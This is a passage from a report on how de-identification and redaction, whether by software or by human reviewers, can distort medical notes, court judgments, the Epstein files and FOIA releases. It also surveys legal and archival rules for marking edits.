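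Age matters to many diagnoses. A new headache with pain on chewing suggests giant cell arteritis in a 75-year-old but hardly ever in a 25-year-old. The disease inflames the arteries and can cause blindness. HIPAA's checklist allows both ages to stay in the notes, but a tool that treats every age as an identifier would remove them. Aghakasiri and colleagues do not report a separate rate for lost ages, although the instructions for CIRE count the loss of an age as clinically meaningful.

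Those instructions questionably leave out the loss of a test date. Suppose a note gives a low and a high result for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. A rise over a few hours points to a heart attack in progress, while a fall suggests that the damage is subsiding. If a tool masks both dates and times, the reader may not be able to tell whether the level rose or fell, but CIRE could still score the note as having lost nothing.

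Date shifting preserves the intervals between events only if the tool finds every date. Morpheus shifts the dates in each note, but it missed 55 expressions of time, mostly phrases such as a month and year in the patient's history. The paper counts these only as privacy failures, but they could also distort the history. If a note says that a patient had heart surgery "in March 2019" and was admitted on June 10, 2019, and the tool moves only the second date back by five months, the surgery will appear to come after the admission.

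### A relative's illness in the patient's history

Doctors often write about relatives, because many diseases run in families. Take an invented note about a patient called Ruth and her sister Joan:

> Joan had breast cancer at 41. Ruth has found a lump.

If a tool masks both names in the same way, the note reads:

> [NAME] had breast cancer at 41. [NAME] has found a lump.

A reader could easily conclude that the patient has had cancer before and that it may have returned. The source instead supports the concern that she may have inherited a higher risk of cancer.

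Labels for different kinds of people prevent confusion over who did what only if the tool assigns them correctly. *An Extensible Evaluation Framework Applied to Clinical Text Deidentification* found that two tools, MIST and NeuroNER, sometimes labeled patients' names as those of medical staff. This error could turn "Mr Hale refused the drug" into "[DOCTOR] refused the drug".

Another approach is to replace each name with the person's relationship to the subject of the record. *De-identification of child protection intake reports using relationship-based replacement (DI-REBAR)* tested this outside medicine. Recall ranged from 0.61 to 1.00 depending on the type of identifier, partly because the system had no list of nicknames. A report could therefore mention "the sister" in one sentence and "Joanie" in the next, as if they were two people. The researchers preferred removing too much to removing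 too little because over-masking does not increase the risk of identification, but it can make it harder for a reader to work out whose illness the report describes.

None of these studies measured how often a relative's illness ended up in the patient's history. The nearest evidence comes from Osborne and colleagues, who found that a trained model could still distinguish findings about the patient from findings about other people after surrogates replaced the names. That result is reassuring for consistent surrogates but doesn't apply to identical masks.

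### Patients whose names software misses

A hospital's promise that its notes are de-identified may be less true for some patients than for others. For *In the Name of Fairness* (2023), Xiao, Pollard and colleagues ran nine de-identification tools on 16,000 notes. They created the notes by inserting names from 16 sets into 100 templates based on real discharge notes. The sets differed by gender, the racial group most associated with the names, and how popular the names were and when.

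Most of the nine tools had significant gaps between groups in how well they recognized names. The commercial services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google all recognized names associated with White and Hispanic people better than those associated with Black and Asian people. On average, the nine tools recognized rare White names better than more common Asian ones. Names that are also English words or places, such as "An" and "Cleveland", were the hardest to recognize, but they did not explain all of the difference between groups.

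Philter, a rule-based program, performed almost identically across racial groups but was imprecise, since only 23% of what it flagged was a name. Retraining was more promising. When Xiao and colleagues trained spaCy, a general tool, on clinical notes containing a wide range of names, its recall rose from 62% to 95%, though the gap between racial groups narrowed only slightly. A second tool, NeuroNER, improved less overall, but its racial gap shrank by more than half.

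Newer tests suggest that the problem persists. Zambare and colleagues put names and other identifiers from Mandarin, Hindi, Spanish, French, Bengali and regional varieties of English into clinical notes. De-identification performance fell substantially, and large language models did not fix this. Small models trained on a limited number of such examples did better than larger ones.

Short names may also be more likely to be missed. In the British side-effect reports that Meldau and colleagues studied, the model caught 94% of name fragments longer than three characters but only 75% of shorter ones. Some of the short fragments may have been initials, but many surnames, such as Ng and Li, are that short.

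*Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (Pham, Kairouz and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models on about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organization, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. One is Adomite, which resembles the mineral adamite. The test sentences were not medical notes. GPT-5, since superseded, recognized 97% of common American first names, 82% of the names that resembled syndromes and 12% of those that resembled minerals. Volunteers in a survey also failed to recognize about a third of a selection of names that the models often missed.

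Protecting more medical terms from redaction can reduce over-redaction, but it can also expose patients' names. A longer list of protected terms keeps "Parkinson's disease" in the notes, but a tool that ignores context will also keep the surname of a patient called Parkinson.

### Why a small average effect can hide a serious error

Some researchers have found that de-identification does little harm to models that learn from the notes. *End-to-end pseudonymization of fine-tuned clinical BERT models* reports that privacy protection was compatible with "maintained data utility". It explains that replacing words or phrases with similar information often leaves a text's overall meaning unchanged. For example, a model that learns to recognize pneumonia from thousands of notes does not need the patients' real surnames.

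De-identification is more likely to hurt performance when the task depends on what the software hides. In *Using Large Language Models to Abstract Complex Social Determinants of Health* (2024), Ralevski, Taiyab and colleagues had GPT-4 look for unstable housing in the notes of pregnant women. It found 78% of the cases in the original notes and 70% in the de-identified versions, while precision stayed at about 94%. The researchers had warned that hiding dates and places might cause problems. For example, if a woman is staying at a named shelter, the name may be the only sign in the note that she has no home.

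De-identification can introduce serious errors into individual records even when its average effect is negligible. Suppose a model gives the right answer for 90% of 10,000 original notes. If de-identification reverses an important fact in 20 patients' notes, and the model then gets all 20 wrong, its accuracy falls only to 89.8%. Chance alone could produce a difference of that size between two sets of 10,000 notes.

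An average error rate can also hide a large error in one area of medicine. Terms named after people, such as "Parkinson's disease", made up under 3% of the details that Rorris and colleagues checked, so losing a fifth of them raised the overall error rate by only half a percentage point. A study of Parkinson's disease that used notes edited this way could miss many patients.

### Research and care

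When de-identified notes are used for research, the hospital normally keeps the originals, and nobody treats a patient based on the edited copies. If the software removes a dose, the study loses a data point. Such losses can bias the study, which may influence the treatment of many people, but researchers can check a sample against the originals or exclude a variable that the software often damages.

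The same mistake is more dangerous if the edited note is used to treat the patient. A hospital might send a de-identified note to an outside specialist or an AI service for advice, then copy the answer into the patient's chart. If the software had deleted a penicillin allergy without marking the deletion, the adviser might recommend penicillin. The treating doctor may not catch the mistake unless they check the original note before acting.

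Ralevski and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use the results of the housing study to find patients who need help. A missed case makes the total in a survey of housing problems slightly too low, but in an outreach program it means that a pregnant woman may not be offered help. They call human review essential before anyone uses the results to contact patients or make decisions about their care. Reviewing only the patients the model flags would not be enough, because the model doesn't flag the cases lost through de-identification.

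*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes. The rate of invented content was 1.47% and the rate of omissions was 3.45%, and 44% of the inventions could have affected diagnosis or treatment. The models were writing new notes, so these rates may not apply to de-identification. But a model that regenerates a whole note to remove a name can make both kinds of mistake, and the doctor who receives the note will usually expect only the name to have changed.

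## Redaction errors in court and government records

People who read a published judgment or a released government file usually can't see the unredacted version, whereas a researcher who finds something odd in a de-identified medical note can sometimes ask the hospital to check the original. People may also read court and government records to find out whether a judge or official acted properly, so an error can mislead them about the government as well as the people in the record.

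### What courts hide

US Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 5.2 limits the personal details in civil filings. Unless a judge orders otherwise, a filing may give only the last four digits of a Social Security, taxpayer or financial account number, only the year of a person's birth, and only a child's initials. The lawyer or party who files the document must make these edits, and the court clerk doesn't have to check them.

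The rule leaves adults' names in and seldom removes anything that affects the outcome of a case. Exact age is an exception. Suppose a man born in 2008 signed a contract in June 2026 and wants to cancel it because he was a minor. His year of birth doesn't show whether he was 17 or 18, so his lawyer should write "he was 17 when he signed".

Many European courts publish judgments without the names of private individuals, often using initials or other letters in their place. Since 2023 the EU's Court of Justice has given many such cases computer-generated names, with a note that the names are fictitious. Replacing a name rarely hides why a court ruled as it did. But replacing names is often not enough to protect someone, because other details in the judgment can also identify them, and those details can be the ones that decided the case.

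Many cases in the European Court of Human Rights depend on how long national proceedings lasted. A tool that deletes every date from such a judgment removes the evidence for the ruling.

Replacing a specific term with a broader one can also remove the fact that a decision depends on. The examples below are invented, but the first follows INTACT's rule of reducing a full date to a month and year, and the second replaces "Catholic" with "Monotheist", as INTACT does.

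| Legal question | Source | Edited version |
|---|---|---|
| Did she apply within six months? | The final decision came on March 3, 2004, and she applied on September 10, 2004. | The final decision came in March 2004, and she applied in September 2004. |
| Did the school discriminate by religion? | The school rejected a Catholic teacher and hired an Orthodox one. | The school rejected a monotheist teacher and hired another monotheist. |
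| How much was the injury worth? | The court awarded €400,000 because the claimant, a concert pianist, had lost the use of a finger. | The court awarded €400,000 because the claimant, an employed person, had lost the use of a finger. |

The woman in the first case applied a week late, but the edited dates don't show whether she met the deadline. A reader of the second judgment may think that religion had nothing to do with the school's choice. The third edit is probably the most harmful, because a lawyer could cite the edited judgment as authority for paying €400,000 to any employee who loses the use of a finger. The phrase "a claimant whose work depended on fine control of the fingers" would hide the profession but keep the reason for the award.

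The tests of INTACT might not reveal these losses, because an injury case stays in the same broad subject group whether the claimant is a pianist or an "employed person". A more direct test would have lawyers read the facts in each version and predict the ruling.

### The Epstein files

The Epstein Files Transparency Act, enacted in November 2025, requires the US Justice Department to publish nearly all its unclassified records on Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender who died in jail in 2019, and his associate Ghislaine Maxwell. The Department may remove victims' personal details and certain other material, such as images of abuse, but it may not withhold anything because of embarrassment, reputational harm or political sensitivity.

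The Department of Justice's *Attorney Review Protocol for Epstein Files* (2026), a memorandum dated January 4, contains the instructions for reviewers. Reviewers first had to decide whether each document was relevant. If they tagged it as irrelevant or a duplicate, they moved on to the next. Otherwise they marked redactions in the review software and selected the legal grounds from a list.

The software highlighted names from a confidential list of victims. The Department warned reviewers that the highlighting could miss misspelled names and catch names that were not on the list, and that it did not work on spreadsheets or images. Reviewers also had to hide several other kinds of detail:

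- the names of victims' relatives and associates, if these could identify a victim;
- the faces of all women except Maxwell and well-known public figures;
- the names of most government employees;
- descriptions of child sexual abuse in witness statements and police reports.

For Epstein himself, the Department told them to remove only his Social Security number and phone numbers, and specifically to leave in his email addresses.

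Reviewers had little time for these judgments. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ's Epstein Files Staffing Surge Beset by 'Very Rocky Start'* (2026) cites a person familiar with the work as saying that the Department's Criminal Division required each of 232 employees to review 1,000 pages a day. That target would have left about 29 seconds per page over an eight-hour day without breaks. More than two-thirds of the employees missed it.

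On January 30 the Department of Justice released more than 3 million pages, bringing the total to nearly 3.5 million. In a letter to Congress, *Epstein Files Transparency Act* (2026), the Department wrote that more than 500 people had done the first review and 40 specialized attorneys had then checked a sample. It conceded that inconsistencies "will likely exist". For example, it had at first redacted some people's names in case they were victims and later decided to leave them visible, but only in documents reviewed from then on. This change could explain some of the uneven redaction, such as the presentation that OPB found in six versions with different parts blocked out.

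Some of the released files exposed victims' personal details. The Salina Post (2026) reported that the Department took documents down when victims raised concerns and aimed to repost corrected versions within 24 to 36 hours. Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche described the redaction errors as sporadic.

Members of Congress could read unredacted versions from February 9, but the Washington Times (2026) reported that they could see only documents the Department had already released, not all 6 million pages it had initially collected. In ABC News' *Lawmakers who reviewed unredacted Epstein files blast DOJ over blacked-out names* (2026), Representative Jamie Raskin said he found "tons of completely unnecessary redactions" as well as victims' names that reviewers had failed to hide. Representatives Thomas Massie and Ro Khanna, who wrote the Act, said reviewers appeared to have wrongly hidden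 some men's names.

Blanche restored several names, including that of Les Wexner, a retired chief executive, after Massie raised questions in public. Blanche replied that Wexner's name already appeared thousands of times in the files and that the Department was hiding nothing. Those other appearances make a deliberate attempt to hide Wexner's connection to Epstein less likely, but they don't explain why a reviewer removed his name from that document.

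On June 25, Judge Emmet Sullivan ordered the Department to unredact several files or explain why it could not (CBS News, *Judge orders DOJ to either unredact more Epstein files or explain why*). The Department refused to release more, defended its redactions as appropriate (ABC News, *DOJ declines to turn over additional Epstein files, says redactions were appropriate*, 2026), and asked for another 60 days (Deese, *DOJ defends withholding more Epstein files after ordered release*, 2026). At the end of July, a federal judge was still considering whether the redactions were proper (Scripps News, *Judge reviewing whether DOJ over-redacted Epstein documents*, 2026).

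### Whether AI caused the errors

In November a declaration in a lawsuit by the journalist and attorney Katie Phang identified the review software as Everlaw, a platform with AI features. Raw Story's *DOJ’s 'egregious' Jeffrey Epstein redactions flagged by legal expert* (2026) describes the declaration as sworn but says it was unclear whether reviewers had used Everlaw's generative AI tools for the excerpts Phang discussed. Lawyers can use such a platform just to read documents and draw black boxes on them.

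Phang also pointed to a document in which Epstein's own email address was blacked out, which conflicts with the January instructions. Reviewers had to remove most other people's email addresses, so one of them may have forgotten the exception. The instructions that Phang discussed also explained how to apply redactions in batches, and a single batch command can repeat one person's mistake across many documents without any AI. Or someone outside the Department may have hidden the address, because the Department left existing redactions in place in documents it received from third parties.

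The January 30 letter repeatedly describes the review as manual. Tight deadlines, a changing list of names and highlighting that missed misspellings could account for both the exposed victims and the unnecessary black boxes. AI may have contributed, but the public evidence doesn't show it. A log of the edits made by software would help show whether it did.

Sullivan ordered the Department to produce its administrative record, the documents behind its decisions, by December 1. Kelty (2026), in *DOJ's 'strangest' Epstein response blows hole in Todd Blanche's defense*, reports attorney Michael Popok's criticism of a declaration by the Department's chief information officer that was supposed to identify this record. Popok objected that she had not sworn it under penalty of perjury and that it listed only 21 items, about half of them already public. He also said it left out internal communications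 about what to redact, which are probably the best place to look for evidence of how reviewers used the software.

### What readers could wrongly infer from the black boxes

The redactions in the Epstein files covered many different things, and readers could easily misinterpret them.

| What the reader sees | What the reader might conclude | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A blacked-out name in an email | The Department is protecting a powerful man. | The name belongs to a victim, a victim's relative or a government employee. |
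| A photograph of a woman with her face hidden | She was a victim. | Reviewers hid nearly all women's faces because they couldn't tell who was a victim. |
| A name that is visible in one document and hidden in another | Someone tried to conceal the name. | The Department changed its list between the two reviews. |
| A police report with a long passage blacked out | The passage identifies someone. | The passage describes the abuse of a child. |

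These are inferences that readers could draw from the black boxes, not survey results. But even Khanna, who had seen unredacted files, got the impression that reviewers had hidden every woman's name. The January instructions called for hiding every woman's face, not every woman's name, so reviewers went beyond their instructions if they did hide all the names.

A hidden name is also weak evidence of guilt. According to a statement from Wexner's legal representative, quoted by ABC News, a prosecutor said in 2019 that Wexner was neither a co-conspirator nor a target of the investigation. Neither the black box over his name nor its removal supports the conclusion that he had committed a crime.

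Readers may also be wrong about who made a redaction. Raw Story's *DOJ scrambles to explain Trump redaction in Epstein files* describes a 2017 letter, released in December 2025, in which references to President Trump were blacked out. The Justice Department kept redactions made by third parties, so readers can't tell from a black box alone who added it or when, though they would naturally assume it was the Department.

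The Department published its review protocol with the January release, so a reader who studied it would know, for instance, that a hidden face doesn't necessarily mean the person is a victim. Under this report's definition of misrepresentation, that explanation counts in the Department's favor, but it is much less help to someone who sees one page on social media. Even readers who see an explanation may remain suspicious, as some did in the follow-up experiment by Nyhan and colleagues.

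Short labels such as "government employee" or "redacted before receipt" would have prevented some of these mistakes. Reviewers were already recording the legal grounds for their redactions, so they had some of the information the labels required. But marking a box "victim" could expose someone whom readers can identify from the rest of an email. To reduce that risk, the Department could have used one label for victims, their relatives and their associates, and separate ones for government employees and redactions by third parties.

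The Department left out pages in foreign languages, because its reviewers couldn't judge whether they were relevant, and files that its software couldn't open. No black boxes mark these omissions. The letter to Congress discloses both, but someone searching the public files for a French-speaking witness could find nothing and wrongly conclude that investigators had never spoken to her.

### AI in freedom-of-information offices

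The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records. Agencies can withhold material that falls under one of nine exemptions, such as personal privacy or national security, but they must show where they deleted text and release any parts that can reasonably be separated from the exempt material.

Agencies experimented with AI for this work before the current expansion. MuckRock, a site that helps people file public records requests, describes a State Department model trained on past human decisions about which diplomatic cables to declassify, and a National Archives plan for automatic redaction. According to CJR, a journalism magazine, almost 20% of federal agencies use machine learning or other AI to process requests.

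*Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover* (Yildirim, 2026) summarizes a September 2026 Washington Post investigation into what agencies plan to do next. Customs and Border Protection is acquiring a Google tool, the Interior Department is using Microsoft's, and the Justice Department is using tools from Veritone. The health department is developing its own tool, FRED, with a contractor. Employees still review the software's recommendations. *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches ‘radical transparency’ website* (Robles, 2026) reported on November 30 that the health department was testing AI to make its FOIA program more efficient and responsive.

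The Department of Homeland Security separately plans to use AI to find and redact sensitive content. FedScoop's *Homeland Security plans to add more AI to FOIA processing* reports that the department has not yet deployed the tool and has classed it as "not high-impact", which exempts it from some of the government's requirements for managing risk. The Department of Justice helped organize a showcase for FOIA software in 2026, and FedScoop reports that nearly 85% of the almost 40 vendors highlighted AI tools, some of them for redaction.

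### The case for automation

Agencies have good reason to want help processing records requests. Homeland Security received more than a million FOIA requests in fiscal 2025 and processed nearly as many, but its pending requests rose 11%, from 221,068 to 245,572. Across the government, people filed a record 1.7 million requests that year, a million more than a decade earlier.

Between fiscal 2024 and 2025, full-time FOIA staff at 15 departments and 10 independent agencies fell by 16%, and their backlogs grew by 27%. These figures come from *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) by OGIS, the office that oversees FOIA compliance.

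The volume of records is growing too. *The Case For Applying AI to FOIA Processing*, from the University of Maryland College of Information, predicts that larger agencies will hold tens or hundreds of millions of emails, far more than staff could search by hand.

Delay can do as much harm as redaction. The law generally gives agencies 20 working days to respond, but the Education Department took an average of 171 days to complete even a simple request. A journalist investigating a school policy might get the records after the policy has changed. If software could deliver nearly the same records in three weeks, many requesters would accept a few unnecessary redactions, provided they could see and challenge them.

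Human reviewers also withhold too much. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Reimagining FOIA's Technology Infrastructure*, by the law professor Margaret Kwoka, describes over-withholding as a persistent problem and says that fewer than 10% of requests end in full release. That figure doesn't measure over-withholding, since many requested records contain material that an agency can properly withhold. Still, it would be unfair to compare AI with a reviewer who never withholds too much.

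### Over-redaction and legal exemptions

Finding a phone number is much easier than deciding whether an exemption applies. One common ground for withholding, the deliberative-process privilege, protects advice and recommendations that officials exchange before making a decision, but generally not the facts they relied on. Take an invented memo about a bridge:

> The inspector found cracks in three beams. She recommended closing the bridge. The bridge stayed open.

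An agency might lawfully hide the second sentence. Software that treated the whole memo as internal advice might hide the first as well, leaving only "The bridge stayed open." The public would not learn about the cracks, and some readers would probably assume that the inspection had gone well. To avoid this, the software has to distinguish findings from recommendations, which isn't always as easy as it is here.

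Privacy exemptions can be just as difficult. A woman's name may deserve protection in a complaint about a noisy neighbor but not in a government contract she awarded to her brother's company. An agency has to weigh her privacy against what the public would learn from her name about how the government works, and named entity tools are not designed to make that judgment.

Published error rates for redaction tools mostly concern personal details, not these legal judgments. Chen (2025), in *AI-Driven Document Redaction in UK Public Authorities*, cites 98% recall for one system and 97.1% accuracy for another, but only 67% recall for automated tools in a study of real clinical records. Chen objects that developers usually test their tools on prepared datasets, where the right answers are fixed. Officials and requesters often disagree about what an exemption covers, so a tool's score for finding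 names is weak evidence of how well it would apply an exemption.

Training a model on past decisions doesn't solve this problem. Suppose an agency can lawfully withhold 60 of 100 passages, but its staff withheld those 60 and 20 others. A model that agreed with the staff 100% of the time would withhold the same 80 passages, a quarter of which should have been public. Abigail Kunkler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center made the same criticism, telling FedScoop that using AI "almost guarantees" over-redaction at Homeland Security. That may be too strong, since an agency could train a model on decisions that independent experts had corrected, but the risk is real because past decisions are the cheapest training data available.

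A useful test would have several FOIA specialists independently review a sample of documents without seeing the software's suggestions. The agency could then report, for each exemption, how often the software withheld material that should be public and how often it released material that should not be. It should also report how often the specialists disagreed with each other, because no tool can match all of them when they do.

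Staff who review the software's suggestions may catch many errors, but less reliably when they are short of time. Yildirim points to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment. Reviewers may also worry more about exposing a private detail than about redacting too much, since a victim whose address becomes public can be harmed immediately, while a requester often can't tell that a redaction was unnecessary.

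In *AI Meets FOIA Law*, Coyle (2026) argues that automated searches and redactions must meet the requirements that courts and agencies have already established, and proposes protocols for ensuring this. An agency that defends a redaction in court would have to explain why an exemption applies, not just that software recommended the redaction.

### What UK authorities reported

Chen sent freedom-of-information requests about redaction to 44 UK public authorities in healthcare, government and higher education. Only one reported actively using AI for redaction. Half replied that they held no information on a formal redaction policy. Chen also found poor record-keeping and gaps in staff training.

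The sample was small and Chen selected it deliberately, so one in 44 is not a national estimate. Chen's study appeared in December 2025, and more authorities may have adopted AI since. The lack of policies may be the more important finding, because an authority that hasn't written down what its staff should remove will have trouble configuring software or checking the software's output for mistakes.

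Delays are a problem in the UK too. Chen reports that authorities received 70,475 requests in 2023, up 34% from 2022, while the share they answered on time fell. In some cases an authority can refuse a request because redacting the records would be too much work, as a tribunal confirmed in a 2019 case involving the Home Office and Cruelty Free International. Software that did part of the work could therefore make some records available that the public would otherwise never see, even if its first draft redacted too much.

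### Grading tasks by risk

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* (September 2026), Adam Marshall, a lawyer who has litigated FOIA requests for journalists, proposes a way to decide where agencies should use AI. Agencies would first grade each task by how likely an error is and how much harm it could do. They would then test whether the software helps them release as much nonexempt information as possible, as quickly as possible.

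Marshall classes acknowledging a request, answering questions about its progress, and sorting documents or removing duplicates as low-risk tasks, and decisions "at the core of FOIA" as high-risk. Choosing what to redact seems to belong in the high-risk group, because a mistake can expose a private person or hide official misconduct.

This approach is more sensible than a single rule for all AI, and it conflicts with Homeland Security's decision to class its redaction tool as not high-impact. Marshall also criticizes a 2025 memo from the Office of Management and Budget for leaving FOIA off its list of presumed high-impact uses. A FOIA advisory subcommittee asked the Justice Department for guidance on AI in 2024, and Marshall reports that the Department had still not issued any.

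Removing duplicates may be riskier than Marshall suggests. In the Epstein review, a document tagged as a duplicate got no further attention. If software mistook a longer email chain for a copy of a shorter one, the last reply, perhaps one in which an official changed her mind, could be left out with no black box to mark the omission.

Using AI to decide which documents are relevant carries a similar risk. Customs and Border Protection's FOIA office has a platform called RelativityOne, which learns from reviewers' choices and can then tag documents as relevant or not automatically. If it wrongly tags a document as irrelevant, a requester who doesn't know the document exists can't challenge its omission the way she could challenge a redaction. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute told FedScoop that Homeland Security's public inventory of AI uses leaves out this capability, although it is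 the one most likely to trigger a high-impact review.

Marshall's second step also needs a measure of how accurately releases represent their sources. An agency could release more pages in less time and still mislead people, for example by publishing the whole file on the bridge except the sentence about the cracks. Checking a sample of releases against the sources would reveal such errors, which would not show up in page counts or response times.

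## Rules for marking edits that change meaning

Short labels on the black boxes in the Epstein files could have kept readers from mistaking a government employee for a protected suspect. Lawyers, journal editors, archivists and reporters already have rules for telling readers about edits like these. The rules differ in whether readers learn that someone edited the record, and where, how and why. Hardly any require an editor to say whether the edit changed the meaning.

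### Deletions in US government records

FOIA's marking rule for requested records is in 5 U.S.C. 552(b), which the Department of Justice reprints. An agency must show "the amount of information deleted" and the exemption it relied on. If technically feasible, it must show both at the place where it made the deletion. Suppose an agency lawfully withheld the recommendation in the invented memo about the cracked bridge. The released copy might read:

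> The inspector found cracks in three beams. [One sentence deleted under exemption 5] The bridge stayed open.

Exemption 5 covers internal advice, among other things. The reader doesn't learn what the inspector recommended, but she knows that something was deleted between the mention of the cracks and the decision, and she can challenge the deletion.

A separate provision, 552(a)(2), covers material that agencies publish without waiting for a request, such as opinions and staff manuals. According to the text on the Department of the Interior's site, an agency may remove identifying details to protect someone's privacy, but its reasons must be "explained fully in writing". A written explanation gives readers more information than an exemption number.

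Both provisions have an exception. An agency may leave out the mark if including it "would harm an interest protected by the exemption". One exemption, for instance, protects confidential sources. If a police file on a gang of four burglars had a deletion with that exemption marked beside it, the burglars would learn that somebody had given the police information.

A requester who sues can get a fuller account. In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), a federal appeals court required agencies to prepare an itemized index that ties each withholding to an exemption and a justification. Until then, according to the legal research site LLRX, FOIA gave requesters no way to get a description of what an agency was withholding. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Vaughn Indices* says the index should let a judge rule "without actually viewing the documents themselves". An entry for the bridge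 memo might say "inspector's recommendation to her supervisor on whether to keep the bridge open, written before the decision". The Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act* cites a 2010 case in which the Drug Enforcement Administration justified its withholdings with an index and a detailed declaration. But agencies prepare these indexes to defend withholdings in court, so someone who only reads a released file is unlikely to see one.

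FOIA's marking rules are also designed for deletions. Suppose software rewrote "The inspector found cracks in three beams" as "The inspector made several observations". The agency would struggle to state the amount of information deleted, and readers would take the new sentence for the original. The statute has no rule for marking a replacement, presumably because Congress didn't expect agencies to replace text.

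### Completing a misleading extract

At a trial, the usual remedy for a misleading extract is to add the missing words. In *Two Rules of Completeness*, Bouck (2025) takes an example from the official notes to Federal Rule of Evidence 106. A prosecutor introduces a defendant's statement, "The murder weapon was mine", and leaves out the rest, "but I had sold it months earlier". The rule lets the defendant introduce any other part that "in fairness ought to be considered at the same time".

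Under the older common law, the defendant had to wait until his turn to present evidence before introducing the rest of a document. Bouck quotes the worry that an extract can create prejudice that later material can't repair. An edited record carries a similar risk, because a correction published months later won't reach everyone who read the record.

A 2023 amendment extended the rule to unrecorded spoken statements. It also allows the missing part into evidence even if it is hearsay, an out-of-court statement that judges would normally exclude. Some courts reason that a party who misleads the jury with an extract forfeits the right to object to the part that corrects it, according to committee papers in a Colorado Judicial Branch packet (2025).

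Courts disagree about how much of the rest of a recording or statement to admit when one side presents an extract. The narrow view, which most US courts prefer, admits only what the jury needs to understand the part it has already heard. The broad view, which Bouck favors, admits anything that puts the extract in context. In *United States v. Williston*, prosecutors showed clips from an interrogation in which a murder suspect's face looked "unnatural" and without remorse. The judge excluded other clips that showed the suspect crying, though he had offered to let the jury see the whole video, and an appeals court upheld this on the narrow view. A juror who saw only the prosecution's clips could easily have thought that the suspect never cried. In *Charlie Willie Steven v. State of Alaska*, which raised the same dispute, Steven argued that the state's redactions "unfairly altered the meaning"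 of his words in a recorded conversation, while the state replied that the missing parts were unnecessary for context.

Rule 106 is the closest of the rules discussed here to a test of fidelity, because the judge has to decide whether the missing words would change how a jury understands the rest. But it works only because the opposing party usually knows what is missing and has a reason to object. A researcher reading a de-identified note has no one to object on her behalf. The remedy is also to restore the missing text, which an editor can't do when that text would identify a patient.

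### Brackets and ellipses in quotations

Legal and scholarly writers mark their own edits to a quotation, using three dots for a cut and square brackets for an insertion or a change. Bouck's article illustrates how strictly lawyers follow this convention. He writes "[C]ertain" when he capitalizes the first letter of a quoted phrase, brackets a comma he adds to a sentence from 1820, and notes "emphasis added" when he italicizes words.

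These marks show where the edit is and roughly what kind it is, but three dots can stand for one word or several pages. They also don't guarantee that the edit preserved the meaning. "The scan did . . . show a tumor" is correctly punctuated, but it reverses the finding if the omitted word is "not". A careful scholar would never make that cut, but readers can't tell from the dots whether the scholar was careful.

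Readers of scholarly work can also usually find the original through a footnote, which may be why a mark as small as an ellipsis has been good enough for them. The reader of an anonymized record normally can't look up the source, so an ellipsis would protect her much less.

### Patients and interview subjects

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) recommends that authors who de-identify a patient's characteristics give an assurance that the changes "do not distort scientific meaning", and that editors tell readers so. In a report on early menopause, for example, the authors could leave out the patient's town but could not change her age from 34 to 54.

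The assurance is useful, but it doesn't tell readers which details changed, and it relies on the authors' judgment of which details are scientific. In the drug report that changed a patient's location from Hull to Derby, the authors could honestly give the assurance, but it would mislead someone who later used the report to map such reactions.

The ICMJE would often prefer that authors not alter anything. It asks them to omit identifying details that aren't essential, and to publish essential ones only with the patient's written consent, after showing her the manuscript. If a patient agrees to let authors publish her real age and job, they don't need to disguise them. Getting this consent is practical for a single case report but not for a hospital with a million notes.

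The ICMJE also says that when an editor finds an error after publication, the journal should publish a notice of what changed, post a dated new version, and keep the earlier versions, labeled as out of date. By that standard, the Census Bureau should have reissued corrected versions of its 2000 files, which had wrong ages, instead of just adding a note. An archive of anonymized records would need one exception, because an earlier version that exposed a patient's name shouldn't stay in public view.

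Archives of research interviews have more detailed rules. The UK Data Service's *Anonymising qualitative data* advises researchers to mark replacements with brackets or tags, keep the unedited version, and store a log of "all replacements, aggregations or removals" separately from the edited files. The service's *Anonymisation for text data* suggests writing "[section removed]" where a passage is missing and describing the changes in the information that accompanies the data.

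Both pages use the same example. A speaker recalls her first job, near her home in Norwich, and three colleagues, including Julie, who is still a close friend. An over-anonymized version replaces nearly every detail with "X", so readers can't tell which colleague became the friend. The archive's recommended version replaces Norwich with "[city in Eastern England]" and Julie with "[colleague 2]", so readers can follow the friendship and see which words aren't the speaker's own.

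A less careful example from the UK Data Service turns a speaker's account of moving to Paris and living on a street near the Louvre into "I lived abroad for several years". The new sentence has no brackets to show readers that it was edited. The quoted part of the original doesn't mention several years, though the quotation trails off and the speaker may have said so later. If she didn't, the editor has added a fact to her testimony while appearing only to make it vaguer.

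### Invented people

In *Fabrication as Ethical Practice*, Markham (2012) defends protecting research participants through composite accounts, which combine several people or events into one, and fictional dialogue based on fieldwork. She describes two colleagues who studied young people's blogs about subjects such as suicide, anorexia and cutting. Anyone with search software could have traced a quoted sentence to its writer, so the researchers wrote their own representative blog posts. The publisher accused them of faking data and told them to provide a more accurate version or withdraw the paper, and they withdrew it.

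This is a strong case for doing *something* unusual, because changing a blogger's name doesn't protect her if readers can use her words to find her blog. Markham also objects more generally to the US government's definition of research misconduct, which includes "making up data or results", because it treats data as something that exists before the researcher arrives. In her view, every account of social life selects and shapes its material. In a post about the draft, *Finally going to press, the Fabrication Article* (Markham, 2011), she explains that she chose the word "fabrication" to challenge the assumption that invention shows a lack of integrity.

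She is right that researchers always select what to quote. But even a selective quotation is evidence that somebody said those words, while an invented post is evidence only of what the researcher thinks such a person would say.

Her critics have mostly worried about trust. When she told a conference that she had invented a dialogue, some colleagues thanked her for admitting to a practice they had wanted to use themselves. Others were shocked and, by her account, asked, "How can I trust what you say anymore?" *Ethical Dilemmas in Qualitative Research with Youth On/Offline* calls her argument "radical" and contrasts it with guidelines from the Association of Internet Researchers, which emphasize minimizing harm and the researcher's responsibility where codes of conduct are insufficient.

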